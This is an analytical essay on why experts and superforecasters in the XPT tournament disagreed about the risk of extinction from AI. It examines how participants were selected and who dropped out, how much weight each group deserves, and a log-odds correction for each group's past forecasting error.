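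These cases show that doing well on short-term questions isn't enough to make people dismiss AI risk. The selection argument could still hold in a weaker form, in which tournaments lower people's estimates on average and an interest in AI raises them again for some. To test that, researchers would need to put the same questions about AI to a platform's best forecasters, whether or not they had shown any interest in AI, and to its ordinary users, then compare the answers. Samotsvety isn't a suitable sample because its members chose to spend weeks reading about AI risk, and superforecasters aren't either, because many of them had worked together for years.

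## How the experts were selected and how far to discount each group

Selection could have raised the experts' estimates, just as it could have lowered the superforecasters'. Nobody chose the XPT's experts for the accuracy of their forecasts. They had decided to study a danger and then volunteered for a long project about it. People who were already worried may have been more likely to do both.

### Who joined as an expert

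In spring 2022, Tetlock's team advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum for people who had "studied existential risk topics, formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. The forum is a website for the effective altruism movement, to which several of Samotsvety's members belong. The team offered participants $2,000 to $10,000, and its advertisement, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, included an endorsement from the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders.

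Two analysts then sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. This process checked applicants' expertise but couldn't ensure they were typical of their fields. FRI expected its biological-risk experts to be more worried than, for example, people at a conference on global health security.

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters told the Forecasting Research Institute that they had attended an effective altruism meetup. Concern about AI is common in the movement, so this difference could have raised the experts' estimates.

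Meetup attendance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If people who had attended a meetup typically gave estimates ten times as high as people who hadn't, the 33-point difference in attendance would make the experts' typical estimate about twice the superforecasters' (10^0.33 ≈ 2.1). Attendees' estimates would have to be about 500 times as high to produce the full eightfold gap. These calculations treat medians as if they were geometric averages. But the 42% attendance rate covers experts in every field, and the rate may have been higher among the AI experts. If it was 70%, a 30-fold difference between attendees' and non-attendees' estimates would produce the full gap.

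People can also select themselves through their choice of career, long before any tournament. Imagine 1,000 equally well-informed people, of whom 900 put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.4% and 100 put it at 10%. If 2% of the first group and 20% of the second go to work on AI risk, the field will have 18 people who say 0.4% and 20 who say 10%. Its median estimate will be 10%, even though its members know no more than the other 962 people.

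*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading about the dangers may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about them. FRI's skeptics hardly changed their estimates after reading about the dangers, but FRI had picked them because they were already unconvinced.

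### Who dropped out and who stayed away

A commenter on FRI's announcement of the XPT results gives the dropout rates as 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of two versions of FRI's paper, quotes a footnote that allows a check. According to the footnote, 72 superforecasters and 39 experts completed all four stages. Out of 89 and 80 people, that means 17 superforecasters and 41 experts left, which gives exactly the reported rates. (If there had been 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, as FRI's summary of the AI results has it, the rates would have been 10% and 56%.)

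The dropouts probably had little effect on the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from AI. That median covers 88 people, 16 more than finished, so FRI evidently counted forecasts from people who left early. The dropouts matter more for the finding that neither group persuaded the other. Half of the experts had left by the end, and FRI can't know whether the people who left would have been easier to persuade than those who stayed.

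The same commenter suggests that staying in the tournament was a much odder choice for an expert than for a superforecaster, who already forecast as a hobby. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to unconventional ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. FRI could test part of this by comparing the first forecasts of experts who left with those of experts who stayed. Personality tests would also help, as would a comparison group of academics from unrelated fields who were willing to give as much time.

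Selection may also have worked in the opposite direction. In his interview, published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend 50 hours forecasting them. This concerned him only slightly, because the XPT experts' estimates resembled those in earlier surveys of experts. The resemblance is limited reassurance, since people who worry about a danger may also be more willing to answer surveys about it.

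Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong and would rather do crosswords or read. The superforecasters who joined may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Adding three zeros to the 88 answers would move the median by only one or two places in the ranking, but others may have declined for the same reason without saying so.

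Both groups also saw a list of earlier estimates of the risk from AI, most of them around 5%. A comment on *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* suggests that this anchored the experts, whose median was close to that, at 3%. Anchoring would pull estimates toward 5%, so it could have raised some experts' answers and lowered others. It is unlikely to have made the superforecasters' estimates too low.

### When nobody can check the answer

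The journal article by Karger and colleagues offers the explanation that people look for confirming evidence when their forecasts won't be scored soon. This explanation doesn't depend on who joined. The participants most worried about AI were extreme only in their long-range forecasts, and they also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

A forecaster could hold extreme views only about the distant future without being biased. For example, someone who expects no danger before 2030 and a 0.5% risk of extinction every year after that would give a 0% chance of extinction by 2030 and about 30% by 2100. Similarly, Karger told Rodriguez that an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line near its start, so people who expect very different futures can make the same forecast for next year. FRI compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least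 worried, and found that their median forecasts were far apart on hardly any short-run questions.

FRI concedes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that at least some of the short-run questions failed to predict existential risk. If worried and unworried people expect the same results in 2030, those results can't show who is right about 2100. The pattern in the journal article could therefore come from poorly chosen questions as easily as from a search for confirming evidence.

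People tend to assume that others think as they do, so worried people commonly overestimate how worried others are. If unworried participants underestimated other people's forecasts by as much, the finding wouldn't be evidence of anything particular to the worried ones. Superforecasters predicted the experts' forecasts about as well as the experts did, which is some evidence that they didn't make this mistake badly.

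The explanation could also apply to superforecasters. They earned their reputation on questions that were scored within months, and the XPT's questions about 2100 lacked that check. They had even less to fear from a wrong answer than worried forecasters did. Someone who gives a high chance of extinction by 2030 will look foolish in 2030 if nothing has happened, but if humanity does go extinct, nobody will be left to criticize a superforecaster who gave a very low chance.

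The XPT's estimates don't clearly show disagreement growing as feedback becomes more remote. The gap between the groups' median estimates for extinction from AI grew from 0.02 percentage points for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100, but the ratio between those medians shrank from 200 to 8. Whether disagreement grew depends on which measure better represents disagreement about small probabilities.

Searching for confirming evidence also differs from status quo bias. It strengthens whatever view a person already holds, so it could explain why superforecasters' estimates stayed low through four months of argument, but not why they started low.

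Some of the stubbornness may have had more ordinary causes. *Deep Analysis* quotes the journal article as suggesting that people change their minds more easily when they haven't committed themselves publicly, and that future tournaments might keep forecasts anonymous throughout. Participants who commented on FRI's announcement mentioned team loyalties, hastily written notes and the difficulty of settling complicated disagreements in comment threads. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the question in the meantime.

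### Whom to trust

When Rodriguez asked which group deserved more weight, Karger saw reasons to trust each and declined to choose. He also said the truth might not lie between the two groups' estimates. Both could be too high if people can't tell one in a million from 1%, or too low if the most worried experts had not taken part. He said the results had barely changed his own beliefs about the risks.

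He advised trying a decision with both numbers. If both lead to the same decision, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision, and if they don't, the decision-maker should be less confident. He gave this advice after Rodriguez brought up Matt Clancy's study, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), where the choice of number does matter.

Suppose a $100 billion programme would reduce the risk of extinction from AI by one-hundredth of its current level. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, it would save an expected 304,000 lives if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is right, at about $330,000 per life. If the experts' estimate of 3% is right, it would save 2.4 million, at about $42,000 per life. A government willing to spend $1 million to save a life should fund the programme on either estimate, but one willing to spend only $100,000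 should fund it only if it believes the experts.

Someone who needs a single number could average the two groups' log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Equal weights give 1.1%, a quarter of the weight on the superforecasters gives 1.8%, and three-quarters gives 0.64%. Over that range, the choice of weights changes the estimate less than threefold, but no weighting can correct an error both groups make in the same direction.

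Some people who work on AI risk would give superforecasters' views on AI no weight. They argue that people deserve deference only if they have a good record in the field or belong to a profession that reliably weeds out those who are wrong, as mathematics does, or if they make arguments that hold up when others check them, or are honest and far more intelligent than the listener. On this view, superforecasters meet none of these criteria. They have a poor record on AI benchmarks, and tournaments don't test technical knowledge of AI. The arguments these critics have heard from them are mostly that new technologies have never caused extinction. Nor, the critics say, are superforecasters far more intelligent than AI researchers, many of whom might have become superforecasters if they had entered tournaments.

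Defenders of superforecasters reply that extinction depends on much more than technology. A forecaster has to judge how governments would respond, how quickly companies would adopt AI and how a conflict between people and machines would go. Nobody has a forecasting record across all of these, and an expert on language models may know little about armies. The defenders would start from the superforecasters' estimate and adjust it toward the estimates of people who have forecast AI better. They accept that the missed benchmarks justify some adjustment, but disagree with the critics about how much.

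They also object that the critics use their own opinions about AI to judge superforecasters' reasoning about it. Some of this is unavoidable, since nobody can assess an argument without using their own judgement. But if people deferred only to experts they already agreed with, they would learn nothing by deferring. The critics' better evidence is the benchmark results, which don't depend on anyone's opinion.

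A third view is that the subject of a question matters more than its time horizon. A grant-maker deciding whether to fund an organisation is making a forecast, often about the next year or two, but few people would replace experienced grant-makers with superforecasters. Choosing a chess move also involves a forecast, and a grandmaster will do it better than any generalist. Forecasting elections depends more on common knowledge, so a careful amateur can compete with specialists.

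The resolved forecasts fit fairly well with the view that a question's subject matters more than its time horizon. The XPT's questions about AI benchmarks had short deadlines, which should have suited superforecasters, but the experts did better on all of them. In Tetlock's 25-year study, specialists beat non-specialists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders. If subject does matter more, the selection argument is partly about the wrong feature of the tournaments. Superforecasters may have gone wrong on AI because most of their practice was on politics, regardless of the deadlines.

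### What the source of a belief can show

The selection argument and the complaint about worried experts are both about where beliefs came from. If they are right, a group's opinion is less informative, and we can use probability theory to calculate by how much.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is dangerous, then learns that a group of forecasters is unworried. If the forecasters would be unworried 90% of the time when AI is safe and 30% of the time when it is dangerous, the person's estimate should fall to 3.6%. If habit would leave the forecasters unworried 80% of the time even when AI is dangerous, the estimate should fall only to 9%. If they would be just as likely to be unworried in either case, it should stay at 10%.

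The estimate never rises above 10% in these examples. Evidence that superforecasters habitually expect little change can cancel the reassurance their estimates provide, but it isn't evidence of danger. The estimate would rise only for someone who had already lowered it on the superforecasters' authority. Similarly, if experts would have been worried whether or not AI was dangerous, their worry provides little evidence of danger, but that isn't evidence that AI is safe.

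The reasons people give don't necessarily need this kind of discount, because others can examine them directly. It would be hard to kill people in remote places whether the person who points this out is an AI researcher or a superforecaster who habitually expects little change. An AI with almost any goal might benefit from acquiring resources, even if everyone who says so joined the field out of fear. The number of arguments on each side is less informative, because people who spend their careers on a danger will produce more arguments about it than people who were paid to consider it for one summer.

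Opinions matter most when the reasons behind them are hard to check, as they are in the case for extinction from AI. A reader who discounts both groups therefore has less evidence to use and more need to judge the arguments themselves.

### Correcting both groups in the same way

Another way to discount a group is to measure its past error and correct for it. On the four resolved questions about AI progress, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for domain experts. The expected average is 50% for forecasters who are neither too cautious nor too bold. The correction is the shift in log-odds that would bring a group's average to 50%, applied to that group's estimate of the chance of extinction.

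For superforecasters, a probability of 9.7% is odds of 0.097/0.903, or 0.107. Raising those to even odds means multiplying by 9.3, which adds 2.23 to the log-odds. The same multiplier raises their 0.38% from odds of 0.0038 to 0.0355, a probability of 3.4%. For experts, moving from 24.6% to 50% means multiplying the odds by 3.07, and the same multiplier raises their 3% to 8.7%.

| Correction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
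|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38% | 3% |
| Half the shift in log-odds | 1.2% | 5.1% |
| Full shift, leaving out the olympiad question | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| Full shift | 3.4% | 8.7% |

The full correction raises the superforecasters' estimate to about 3%, the experts' original figure. But the experts underestimated AI progress too, so the same method also raises their estimate, and the match doesn't vindicate their original figure. The ratio between the two groups' estimates falls from about eight to 2.5.

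None of the corrected figures is an estimate of the risk. They rest on only four related questions, so part of each group's error may be bad luck, in which case a full correction would be too large. Halving the shift, as in the table, is one way to allow for this, but the fraction is arbitrary.

The correction also relies on outcomes that are already known. AI progress is an obvious place to look for underestimates because it surprised so many people. But both groups expected too much progress on the XPT's hydrogen and carbon capture questions, and someone who started with those would conclude that the groups' forecasts of technological change should be lowered.

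The largest assumption is that forecasts of human extinction are off by as much as forecasts of test scores. Expecting advanced AI sooner would probably not be enough to raise the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38% to 3.4%. They would also have to be badly wrong about what such AI would do, and benchmark scores don't measure that. The XPT participants who forecast more accurately did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of risk. Karger had expected this in 2024, when he told Rodriguez that even experts who disagreed about how much companies would spend on training the largest AI models didn't seem to differ much about the danger.
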